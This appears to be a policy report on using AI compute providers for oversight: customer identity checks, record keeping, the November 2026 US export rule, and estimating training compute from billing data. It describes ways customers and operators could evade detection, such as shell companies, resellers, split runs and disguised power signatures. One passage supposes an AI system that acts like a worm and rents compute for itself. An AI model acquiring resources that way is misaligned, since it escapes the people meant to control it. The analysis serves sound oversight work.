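# Proposed oversight capabilities for AI compute providers: feasibility, cost and evasion

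## What compute providers control and what they have been asked to do

A compute provider is a company that operates AI computing hardware for outside customers or its own AI teams. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent hardware to a wide range of customers, while Meta runs its data centres mostly for itself. Developers of the most capable AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, and few companies can afford to build and power facilities of that size. Much of the world's large-scale AI work therefore runs on machines operated by a few firms. Since 2023, researchers and governments have proposed using this concentration to oversee AI development. Under their various plans, providers would check who their largest customers are, record what those customers use, recognise large training runs, prove to outsiders how much computing took place,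 and suspend runs when the rules required it.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares compute providers at length to banks, which already identify clients, keep records and block illicit transfers for the state. Many later proposals build on this paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the physical facts that support governing AI through hardware. Training needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can restrict access to the chips. Computation can also be quantified, whereas training data and algorithms have no comparable measure.

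Some laws already depend on that number. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, such as multiplications). But Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them. Compute providers are the natural candidates to check these figures because they meter their customers' usage.

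### How a large model runs on a cluster

AI workloads run on accelerators, which are chips built for parallel arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A server, or node, holds several accelerators alongside ordinary processors and storage. Fast links connect the accelerators inside a node, and a second network connects the nodes into a cluster. The data centre supplies power and cooling. AI data centres differ from ordinary ones mainly in how many accelerators they hold and how quickly those accelerators can exchange data.

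A program called the scheduler assigns free hardware to each customer's request. Other management software tracks temperature, power draw and network status so that technicians can find failing machines. On most rented servers, a program called the hypervisor runs between the customer's software and the hardware and keeps each customer's software separate from other customers'. A customer who rents a whole server can often get it without the provider's hypervisor, an arrangement called "bare metal". The customer then runs all the software on the server, while the provider still controls the building and the network.

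A workload is any computing task run on this hardware. The largest single workload has usually been pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large dataset. The cluster splits each batch of data among its accelerators, and each accelerator calculates how the model's weights, its internal numbers, should change. The accelerators then combine their results before the next step begins. Thousands of chips repeat these synchronized steps for weeks, sending a lot of data to one another and little to the outside world. From time to time the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which training can resume.

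Reinforcement learning normally follows pre-training. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests. The weights stay fixed, the load rises and falls with demand, and data flows steadily in and out of the building. Reinforcement learning combines the two kinds of work, since generating the attempts is inference and only updating the weights resembles pre-training. Heim and colleagues treated it as part of a smaller "enhancement" stage, and their conclusion about recognising workloads covers only large-scale pre-training and inference. As developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, that conclusion leaves more of their work uncovered.

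Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs around 60,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators for 90 days, assuming 34% utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves). Using the H100's published peak for 16-bit arithmetic, about 989 trillion FLOP per second, the same assumptions give roughly 38,000 chips. Very few customers use that many chips on either estimate, so the proposals can target a handful of companies and leave ordinary cloud users alone.

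### What a provider sees

Providers collect a good deal of information to bill customers correctly, catch fraud and keep machines working. The table follows Heim and colleagues, who drew on providers' privacy policies and conversations with companies, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. A tenant here is a customer who controls software on rented hardware but not the host system or the building.

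| Layer | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can a tenant distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, payment card, IP address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing and allocation | Type and number of accelerators, hours in use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | Yes, probably at a loss of efficiency |
| Node readings | Accelerator activity, use of memory bandwidth | Some providers; difficult on bare metal | Yes, probably at a loss of efficiency |
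| Operation counters | Operations performed in each number format | Unusual for individual customers | Yes, at a moderate loss of efficiency |
| Contents | Code, training data, model weights | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are the most reliable source of information. From the number of accelerators a customer had and how long the customer had them, a provider can calculate the most computation that customer could have performed. The network layout provides further evidence, because two nodes that cannot communicate quickly are unlikely to have worked on the same training run. Power and traffic readings, part of the routine hardware data known as telemetry, help show what kind of work was under way.

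Large AI workloads tend to run on single-tenant servers, which customers can use as bare metal, without the provider's software. Providers may therefore have the poorest node-level data on the customers that most interest regulators. They would still have billing records and data on power draw and network traffic.

Providers promise in their terms of service not to access customer data unless they need to do so to keep the cluster running or the law compels them. A provider can therefore know that 20,000 accelerators ran near full load for two months without knowing what data the model was trained on, or whether the developer carried out the safety evaluation it describes in public. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-isolated areas that keep code and data from the machine's operator, make a workload's contents even harder for the provider to see, but they may also let a customer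 prove one chosen fact about the workload without revealing the rest.

All of these records are limited to the company's own infrastructure. As Ansari points out, one provider's metadata does not cover hardware on a customer's own premises or the compute that the same customer used elsewhere.

### The four roles and the 2024 verdicts

Heim and colleagues sort the possible duties of a provider into four roles. Security means protecting models and data from theft and sabotage. Record keeping means retaining high-level information about customers and their usage, most of which the provider already has. Verification means actively checking what a customer has declared against what the hardware shows. Enforcement means limiting or withdrawing access. They treat reporting to government separately, since a provider could hold records for years and release them only in response to a warrant. They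 also separate verification from enforcement, because an order to cut off a customer may rest on police intelligence that the provider never had.

| Role | Task | Verdict of Heim and colleagues, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect premises, hardware and networks | Feasible against low-end threats, in a supporting role; inadequate against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeping | Collect and retain usage records | Highly feasible |
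| Verification | Establish the customer's identity | Likely feasible with a rigorous process |
| Verification | Workload classification: decide what kind of task is running | Likely feasible for large-scale pre-training and inference |
| Verification | Compute accounting: estimate how many operations a customer or workload consumed | Feasible for large-scale pre-training and inference |
| Verification | Check details of the code or data | Not possible without direct access to them; TEEs could change this |
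| Enforcement | Cut off an account | Highly feasible |
| Enforcement | Stop a particular model | Not possible without direct access to code or data |

The favourable verdicts all concern things a provider can do from outside the customer's software, while the two capabilities ruled out entirely concern what that software contains. So a provider can easily close an account but cannot identify one forbidden model among everything the account is running.

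These judgements of what providers could do with their existing tools were not tested on a frontier-scale cluster, and the same paper listed classifying deliberately disguised workloads as an unsolved problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) also lists workload classification, workload verification and the enforcement of usage restrictions as unsolved. Heim and Fist co-wrote both papers. The two positions are consistent if "likely feasible" refers to honest customers and "open problem" to dishonest ones.

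Ansari's ratings of April 2026 split along the same line. Billing records are rated deployable today, as is workload classification where customers cooperate, but classification still needs engineering work where they do not. Identity checks also fall short of the top rating because a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over others. These ratings confirm the 2024 verdicts less strongly than they appear to, because Ansari based them on published literature, which for billing records and classification is largely the work of Heim and colleagues. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Measurements against someone trying to evade detection are a better test of the 2024 verdicts, and the first date from late 2026.

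### Proposals and rules since 2023

The main requests to providers and operators, in order of date, with the capability that each one needs:

- October 2023: Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US require know-your-customer (KYC) checks on buyers of compute for advanced AI. Such checks establish who a customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it.
- October 2023: US Executive Order 14110, in force until January 2025, called for reports on very large clusters and on foreign customers' largest training runs, which needs record keeping and workload classification.
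- January 2024: the US Commerce Department proposed that US providers verify the identity of their foreign customers.
- March 2024: Heim and colleagues proposed all four roles, for domestic as well as foreign developers.
- August 2024: California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed; it asked operators of large clusters for customer checks and the ability to shut down a customer's run.
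- June 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for an international "pause button", asked for mandatory KYC, record keeping and access that authorities can revoke.
- June 2026: *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposed taps on a cluster's network traffic, to give an outsider evidence of compute use.
- By August 2026: a package of bills from US Senator Mark Warner would put frontier models and the data centres behind them under federal oversight. Its central demand, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, falls on model developers, who would have to give the National Security Agency access before release.
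- September 2026: *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) asked cloud providers for compute accounting, with a report on each customer's total FLOP twice a year.
- 10 November 2026: Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, asked AI companies to disclose how they divide their compute among purposes such as AI research and serving customers, with outside auditors to check the figures.
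- 17 November 2026: Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a method for such disclosures, in which a company logs every workload in GPU-hours.
- 19 November 2026: a US export rule took effect that makes exporters of advanced chips look into the ownership of foreign data centres' customers and keep records of it, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

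The emphasis of the proposals has shifted over three years. Those from 2023 and 2024 mostly asked compute providers to monitor their customers. Lifland, Dean and Larsen want someone to monitor the AI company's own use of compute, whoever owns the machines. Identity checks help very little with that, because everybody already knows who the user is.

*Beyond Training* (2026) cites Alexander's argument that highly capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make control through cloud providers partly obsolete because users no longer depend on a few large clouds. This objection is strongest for inference. A company pre-training a new frontier model still needs tens of thousands of accelerators and has few places to get them.

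### The tenant and the operator

Two different parties might want to defeat these measures, and a safeguard against one can be worthless against the other.

A tenant that wants to hide its activity from an honest provider can give a false name, change the pattern of its workload, or divide one large run among several accounts or providers so that each part stays below a threshold, a practice known as structuring. It cannot reach the provider's billing system, power meters or network switches, so the provider still has good measurements of the tenant's use.

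An operator, meaning whoever controls the hardware and its full software stack, may try to hide workloads from a regulator. The operator may be the AI developer itself. It controls the billing records, which a tenant could hardly alter, as well as the scheduler's logs, the telemetry and the software that would run any workload classifier. Even a method that reliably recognises training in a provider's data proves nothing to a regulator if the operator can choose which data to hand over.

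This second case matters because many AI developers do not rent from unrelated providers. Google builds data centres for its own products, and Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon. Where developer and provider are the same firm, or profit from the same model, both gain from faster progress and have reason to agree on a false report. Heim and colleagues therefore insist that a company should not escape its duties by labelling its usage "internal". Their remedies for in-house compute are mostly non-technical: inspections, whistleblower schemes, licences for providers, and a registry of who holds advanced chips. They leave technical remedies to further research.

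*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) assumes that the operator may be dishonest and uses a sensor outside the chip to measure the current a GPU draws. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the periodic pattern of training in the power supply of a whole facility. Neither method relies on readings from the operator's software. Both need a regulator with the legal right to install a sensor, which is a larger request than a twice-yearly report.

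Operators also differ in their resources. Ansari distinguishes between commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and states, and argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because nobody can make tampering impossible for a state. This seems a sensible standard for a company subject to domestic courts, since evidence of tampering can lead to a penalty, but between rival governments such evidence can at most show that something is wrong.

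### Three tests for each capability

Whether a capability should be required by law depends first on whether it works on existing infrastructure. Ansari's scale sorts mechanisms by whether they are already in production, need engineering, need research or are only ideas. Providers already have billing records. By an estimate that Ansari cites, tamper-resistant counters inside the chip would take leading chip firms between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to matter. Some capabilities depend on institutions instead. Adding up one customer's usage across competing companies needs no new chip, but it does need a body to which they can all lawfully send the data.

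Oversight requires providers to pay for logging and for staff to investigate alerts, and regulators to pay for inspectors. Customers lose some confidentiality. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate in classification might be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to the government. They expect the burden to stay modest because few customers run workloads of the relevant size. But they acknowledge that compliance costs could keep smaller firms out of the market and strengthen the largest providers, and that strict rules in one country could drive customers to another.

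Few of these measures could stop every determined evader, so it matters how much an evader loses by trying, in money, time or model quality, and how often the attempt still fails. Heim and colleagues expected disguise to waste computation, perhaps enough to deter a developer whose run costs tens of millions of dollars, but they had no measurements. Kimpson and colleagues have since measured the waste for one method, in which an operator varies the work done in each training step to blur its power signature. In small-scale training, this method needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same model quality. If the figure carries over to large runs, even the least wasteful version would nearly double the compute required.

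## Checking customers' identities and keeping records

A cloud company about to rent out several thousand accelerators already knows something about the customer, because the contract is worth tens of millions of dollars, the customer has usually had to request the chips well in advance, and the sales team wants to be sure of payment. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes building on this routine by requiring US providers to establish who their largest customers are, who owns them and what they want the compute for, and to keep this information for investigators. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks are modelled on those used in banking and share several of their weaknesses.

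### The steps of a check

The duty would begin once a customer's total compute passed a threshold. Egan and Heim would measure this in accumulated FLOP, because providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into FLOP. They suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which in 2023 would have covered only a handful of models. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so a developer at that level could afford to comply. Egan and Heim deliberately leave out smaller specialised models, including some that raise concerns about biochemical weapons, because a threshold low enough to include them would produce more reports than the government could handle.

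The threshold would need regular review. Training compute for leading models was doubling every six to twelve months, so more customers would exceed any fixed threshold over time. More efficient algorithms would let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If society became better at handling the risks, the government could raise it.

Nobody knows in advance exactly how much compute a customer will use. The provider would therefore keep a running total of each customer's use, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and finish its checks before the customer reached it. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to cross it by accident, since most use very little compute and a few use orders of magnitude more.

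A running total also overstates the size of any one model because development includes failed and exploratory runs. The two authors estimate that total development compute is two to four times that of the final training run. A customer could therefore cross a threshold set at GPT-4's level while building a considerably smaller model. This does little harm if crossing it only triggers an identity check, but it would matter if it brought heavier duties.

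The table shows what the provider would collect and how each item could be misleading. The items come from Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements.

| Information | Details | What the provider can compare it with | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Proof of incorporation, registered office, directors, senior managers, articles of association, tax number | Government company registers | A properly registered company may be a front |
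| Beneficial owners | Names and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address, identity number | Government registers, sanctions and export-control lists | Shell companies can hide the real owner |
| Purpose | A short description of the project; details of anyone who sublets the compute | Type of cluster, how its chips are networked, chip-hours | The provider cannot see the code or data |
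| Source of funds | Where the customer's capital comes from | Mostly the customer's own explanation | Money can pass through intermediaries |
| Location | IP addresses, large data flows to or from a country of concern | The provider's network records | Traffic can pass through another country |
| Usage | Chip type, chip-hours, changes to the contract | Billing records | A tenant can hardly alter them, but can divide its usage among accounts |

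The US Treasury defines a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. A person who runs a company can therefore be a beneficial owner while holding few of its shares.

The customer's purpose would be the most useful thing to know, but it is the hardest to confirm because the provider cannot look at the code or data. Egan and Heim propose that providers compare the declared purpose with what the customer ordered, since training and inference tend to need different clusters and networking. If a company said it would serve a finished model to users and its usage began to look like training, the provider would ask the company about the change.

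The government would define "high-risk" customer profiles, and providers would report customers who matched them. A customer could match by being on a US sanctions list or the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. Other grounds could include unclear funding, "significant ties" to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than leading models normally take. The compute criterion would deliberately include honest developers at the frontier, to give the government early warning of a jump in capability. The "significant ties" criterion is much vaguer, and a compliance officer who faces a penalty for missing someone will probably report too many customers.

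The provider would keep records of the compute it supplied above the threshold and of the requests it refused. The requirements don't include a retention period. The provider would keep records on ordinary large customers to itself and send only the high-risk cases to the government. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme.

The same checks would confirm that a person or company is behind each large account. In a footnote, Egan and Heim mention an AI system that behaves like a computer worm and tries to rent more compute for itself. That would be harder if providers required a legal entity with verifiable owners.

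### How far the answers can be trusted

The provider itself measures only two items on the list, usage and, to some extent, location. The customer supplies the rest, so a provider can have an exact record of a customer's compute use under a false name. That record still has some value, because an investigator who later identifies the real customer can see how much compute it obtained and when. Heim and colleagues list attribution and forensics after an incident among the main reasons for keeping records.

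Egan and Heim expect identity information to be easy to collect because any large company has already given it to a bank, but shell companies have bank accounts too. In January 2024, after years of trouble with shell companies, the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), began requiring companies registered in the US to report their owners. Egan and Heim hoped this would help providers. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US, so the register offers little help with front companies set up there. Egan and Heim had expected sophisticated customers to keep hiding anyway, and proposed that a government team do its own investigations and spot checks, which would be practical as long as the number of large customers stayed small.

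Banks' compliance with reporting rules has depended heavily on penalties. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. In 1985, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, but customers also became more evasive. Regulators of compute should expect penalties to increase both reporting and evasion. A low number of reported suspicious cases in the first years would be weak evidence of how many existed.

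When an AI company uses its own machines, its identity is not in question. Egan and Heim would consider requiring it to keep the same records of this internal use, but they leave the details to further research.

### US rules before 2026

The US government began work on customer checks before it turned its attention to AI. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing on which customers run their own software) verify the identities of their foreign account holders. The order was meant to stop hackers from renting American servers under false names.

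President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed Commerce to make providers report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce set its own definition, such a model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to verify their customers. Domestic developers had to report their own largest models directly to the government, but their providers had no matching duty. Heim and colleagues proposed that providers also record and validate domestic customers developing frontier models, so that the government would have a second source for what developers reported.

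Commerce brought the two orders together in a proposed rule in January 2024. Each US provider would run a written customer identification programme and collect from foreign customers:

- name and address,
- means and source of payment,
- email address and telephone number,
- the IP addresses used to reach the account, with times of access.

The provider would also have to identify beneficial owners, keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, certify its programme to Commerce every year, and report foreign customers' large training runs.

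The proposed identity checks had no compute threshold because the rule originated in cybersecurity, where a single rented server can do damage. They covered every foreign account, from one hosting a small website to one renting a cluster of 20,000 accelerators, and a provider cannot tell which accounts are foreign without asking domestic customers too. The proposal was therefore much broader than AI oversight required. Egan and Heim had foreseen this problem and recommended two tiers, with light checks on everyone and full due diligence only for frontier-scale customers.

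Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the reports on AI training. The identity checks rested on his own 2021 order, which remained in place, so the two parts of the proposal now had different legal prospects.

### Privacy, cost and competition

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties organisation, objected on the basis of the Stored Communications Act. This 1986 law bars companies that offer computing or communications services to the public from knowingly giving customer records to a government body, unless an exception applies, such as a court order or the customer's consent. A federal agency cannot override a statute by regulation. If the objection is right, a standing duty to report customers' training runs needs an act of Congress, or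 at least a clear statutory exception.

The objection is to disclosure, however, so it does not rule out the arrangement that Heim and colleagues describe, in which providers keep records and release them only under a warrant. That would make the scheme slower, because an investigator would need grounds for suspicion before seeing the records. The delay would weaken one of the main attractions of KYC, which was early warning of an unexpected training run.

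Keeping these records also carries a risk. A provider would hold the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of the directors and owners of leading AI companies, along with a log of how many chips each company used and when. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service could learn a good deal about a company's plans from that log. Egan and Heim expected a strong reaction from industry to anything more intrusive, citing Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI, so their scheme does not collect code, training data or system-level readings.

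Cost is the other common complaint. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the US and $274.1 billion worldwide on financial-crime compliance in 2022. FinCEN's 2024 budget allocation was $229 million, with funding for 350 staff. These sums are a poor guide to the cost of a compute scheme limited to frontier AI, because banks have to monitor enormous numbers of ordinary accounts.

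Supporters of KYC answer both complaints by pointing out that the threshold limits the duty to a few large companies. This is a good answer for Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme, though it weakens over time because more developers pass a fixed threshold every year. It doesn't apply to the Commerce proposal, which would have required small foreign customers to hand over the same details as large ones.

Egan and Heim were more concerned that customers would move to countries with looser rules, in which case American companies would lose business and the US would lose its oversight. At the time, Europe hosted an estimated 25% of the world's data centres. They wanted the US to try diplomacy with its partners first and to threaten to withhold chips only if that failed. Three years later, the US government included that threat in a regulation.

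### The export rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency within the Commerce Department, controls exports of the American chips that foreign cloud companies depend on, though it has no general power over the companies themselves. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, makes access to those chips depend on what a foreign data centre's operator knows about its customers.

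The rule responds to a practice that grew in Southeast Asia, renting advanced chips to companies in China. In October 2023 BIS barred the export of these chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but did not expressly say whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips. Companies in China could not buy the chips but apparently could lawfully rent time on them in these countries.

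Under the new § 744.24 of the export regulations, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that supplies, or will supply, a large amount of compute to restricted companies. The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), across one site or several linked ones. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under US arms embargo that includes China. BIS will decide licence applications case by case.

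Egan and Heim would count operations as a customer uses them, whereas the BIS trigger is based on the capacity the customer can access. A data centre can work out that capacity from the contract before any chip has run, so it needs no running total and no warning at 80%. However, the BIS trigger doesn't distinguish between a customer who rents a large cluster for a week and one who rents it for a year.

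#### Who has to ask whom

The exporter must investigate the data centre, and the data centre must investigate its customers, including whether persons in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control them. The exporter must also obtain and keep records of the data centre's KYC checks, as the National Law Review explains. When the exporter ships without a licence, it must tell the recipient that switching to restricted customers later will require permission.

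WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) both read the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a violation if a data centre declines to answer. The National Law Review describes the refusal more mildly, as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. An exporter who ships anyway takes a serious legal risk on either reading, and a data centre that stays silent may lose its next delivery of chips. That is a stronger incentive to answer than Egan and Heim could offer, and it works on companies that no American regulator can inspect.

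The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre begins with permitted customers and later gives restricted ones access above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. The licence requirement applies to whoever holds the chips at that point. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule still applies to covered American items after they are built into a foreign-made product. WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign sites run by US companies.

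#### Reports and the transition

BIS will receive some information routinely. The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the US are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. An exporter must also report when it relies on the exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or posts for users. WilmerHale notes that this exception does not cover systems that generate new content.

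Companies mostly keep the results of customer checks in their own files. The rule therefore gives BIS records it can use in an investigation, but not a register of who is using large amounts of compute. For the same reason, the rule may also avoid the objection based on the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers give to governments but is much more permissive about customer records that one company gives to another.

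Data centres that were already supplying restricted companies when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking comments until 19 January, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the comment period does not delay compliance and that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the transition. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not specify which prohibition these licences would lift. The rule also does not define "significant" computing power for this purpose, although BIS seems to mean the 12-million threshold.

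#### Legal weak points

BIS may not have the authority for all of this. It previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access but that Congress has not passed. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new statute. A court could agree, at least for the parts of the rule that regulate a service rather than a shipment.

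BIS also maintains that some of the older arrangements were never legal. It says that an existing provision already covered a data centre where a restricted company was the exclusive or main remote user, with more than half of the total compute, and that companies in violation should come forward. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable". An operator that searches its records to comply with the new rule may find evidence of what BIS regards as an old offence, so some will find it safer to know as little as possible about earlier customers.

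The rule is narrow as a tool of AI oversight. It concerns exports and transfers abroad, so it does not oblige a data centre in the US to identify anyone. A company from the US or most other countries could train the largest model ever built without triggering it. The rule adds to the earlier proposals a working example of customer checks with a compute threshold, backed by a penalty that foreign providers care about.

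### Shell companies, resellers and customers' customers

The easiest customer to miss is one who never signs a contract with the data centre. For example, a company in Singapore might rent accelerators in Malaysia to train a model for a client in Shanghai. The tenant is real and solvent, and its documents are all accurate. BIS counts this as indirect access, so WilmerHale tells exporters to look into more distant customers. But the data centre has no dealings with the Shanghai client, so it relies on the tenant's declared purpose, which is the item providers are least able to confirm.

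Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer cautions that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers and data centre operators to the information they now need about their customers' customers. New contracts can require tenants to disclose this information and let the operator cut off a tenant that gives a false answer. To add these clauses to an existing multi-year contract, the operator has to persuade the customer to accept worse terms.

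Resellers create a similar blind spot because they buy capacity in bulk and rent it out in pieces. The original provider sees one large customer with a plausible reason to need many chips. The 2024 proposal would have made foreign resellers of American services verify their own customers, and Egan and Heim would have the provider investigate anyone subletting the compute. Both approaches rely on a company that loses income if a customer fails the check. If the reseller is careless or dishonest, the provider's billing records will accurately show who paid for the chips but not who used them.

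Shell companies can hide who owns a customer, and the US government uses several tests of ownership. The Treasury counts anyone who owns at least 25% of a company as a beneficial owner. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to affiliates that they own by half or more, then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The November 2026 rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, applies the same test to direct exports of chips, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country needs a licence just as its parent does. A provider cannot assume that running one of these tests settles the others. For example, a Chinese investor with 30% of a company is a beneficial owner, but this stake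 alone does not make the company's ultimate parent Chinese.

Official lists help only with companies already identified. A week after the rule appeared, Malaysian data centre operators were advised not to lease space to seven companies on a US blacklist, after concern that AI chips were reaching unauthorised parties (Bakri, 2026, *Elak beri sewa ruang kepada tujuh syarikat disenarai hitam AS*). An operator can check seven names against its customer list in an afternoon. But a company registered last month under a new name will pass that check, and finding out who is behind it means investigating its owners and funding, which takes longer.

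The duty to check customers sometimes falls on a company in the country the controls are aimed at. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 covers certain chips that BIS licenses for sale to China, and requires the final recipient to run "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS can refuse the next licence if it learns of a breach, but it is far less able to learn of one in China than in Malaysia or Brazil. A Chinese provider has little reason to report a Chinese customer to Washington, and the Chinese government may forbid it from doing so.

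All these checks assume a provider that wants to know the truth, or at least fears the penalty for not knowing. If the provider would rather keep the customer, the regulator needs information from someone else. Egan and Heim suggest paying whistleblowers, as US law already does for tips about money laundering. BIS puts pressure on foreign governments, saying it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower standing in the export-control system. Egan and Heim had wanted diplomacy to come before such threats, because a foreign regulator that shares the aim can enter a building and examine the books.

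None of these sources measures how often customer checks catch a disguised buyer, so the difficulty of evading the checks is the better guide to their strength. Registering a company is cheap, but obtaining several thousand scarce accelerators through it is much harder, because the company has to get through a sales negotiation, show where tens of millions of dollars came from, and explain why a business with no history needs so much compute. The same company could rent a few dozen chips from each of many providers and face few questions.

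## Calculating how much compute a customer has used

Compute accounting converts the chip-hours on a customer's bill into operations, the unit in which most legal thresholds for AI are set. The conversion is a simple multiplication, but the bill does not show utilisation, and guessing it wrong can change the result by half. The provider also has to decide which operations count, because customers normally do much more than train one model.

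### Estimating from the bill

What Heim and colleagues call the theoretical compute budget needs only billing data and an assumption about utilisation:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time × utilisation

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 Nvidia H100s for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the cluster would perform about 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Large training runs are well below peak speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10²⁶, so the customer's maximum is just above the threshold, but the likely total is less than half of it.

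For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days at 34% utilisation, the formula gives about 38,000 H100s, whereas Heim and colleagues published a figure of 60,000. The paper omits the calculation, but the most likely explanation is an error in the duration, because a 60-day run at 34% needs about 57,000 chips. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment sent to the US Commerce Department three months earlier, had assumed 60 days at 40% and calculated 48,000 chips, which is within 2% of the formula's result. The difference matters because a regulator who looked only for clusters of 60,000 chips would overlook one of 40,000 that could reach the threshold in the same 90 days.

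Utilisation causes most of the error in such an estimate. The European Commission (2025) assumes 50% in worked examples for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, compared with the 34% and 40% above. For a customer with 40,000 H100s for 60 days, assuming 34%, 40% and 50% gives 7.0 × 10²⁵, 8.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP respectively. Only the last is over the American threshold, so the provider's choice of assumption would decide whether it had to report the customer.

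The other inputs are more reliable. Heim and Egan note that customers rarely share an accelerator, so nearly every chip-hour belongs to one account. According to Heim and colleagues, providers bill for on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours, and for reserved machines in days to months. Long reservations introduce some error because a customer pays for a reserved cluster even when it is idle.

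### Measuring the hardware

A provider can replace the assumed utilisation with readings from the machines. Heim and colleagues call the result an empirical estimate. The table lists the main readings they suggest and the weakness of each.

| Reading | What the provider needs | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Performance counters, which record the instructions a chip executes | Privileged software on the server, sometimes a tool from the chip's maker | Counts repeated and irrelevant work along with the rest |
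| Traffic to and from the chip's memory | Similar access to the server | Workloads differ in how much arithmetic they do on each piece of data |
| Traffic between chips and between nodes | Network equipment; for traffic inside a node, access to the server | Better evidence of which machines worked together than of how much each computed |
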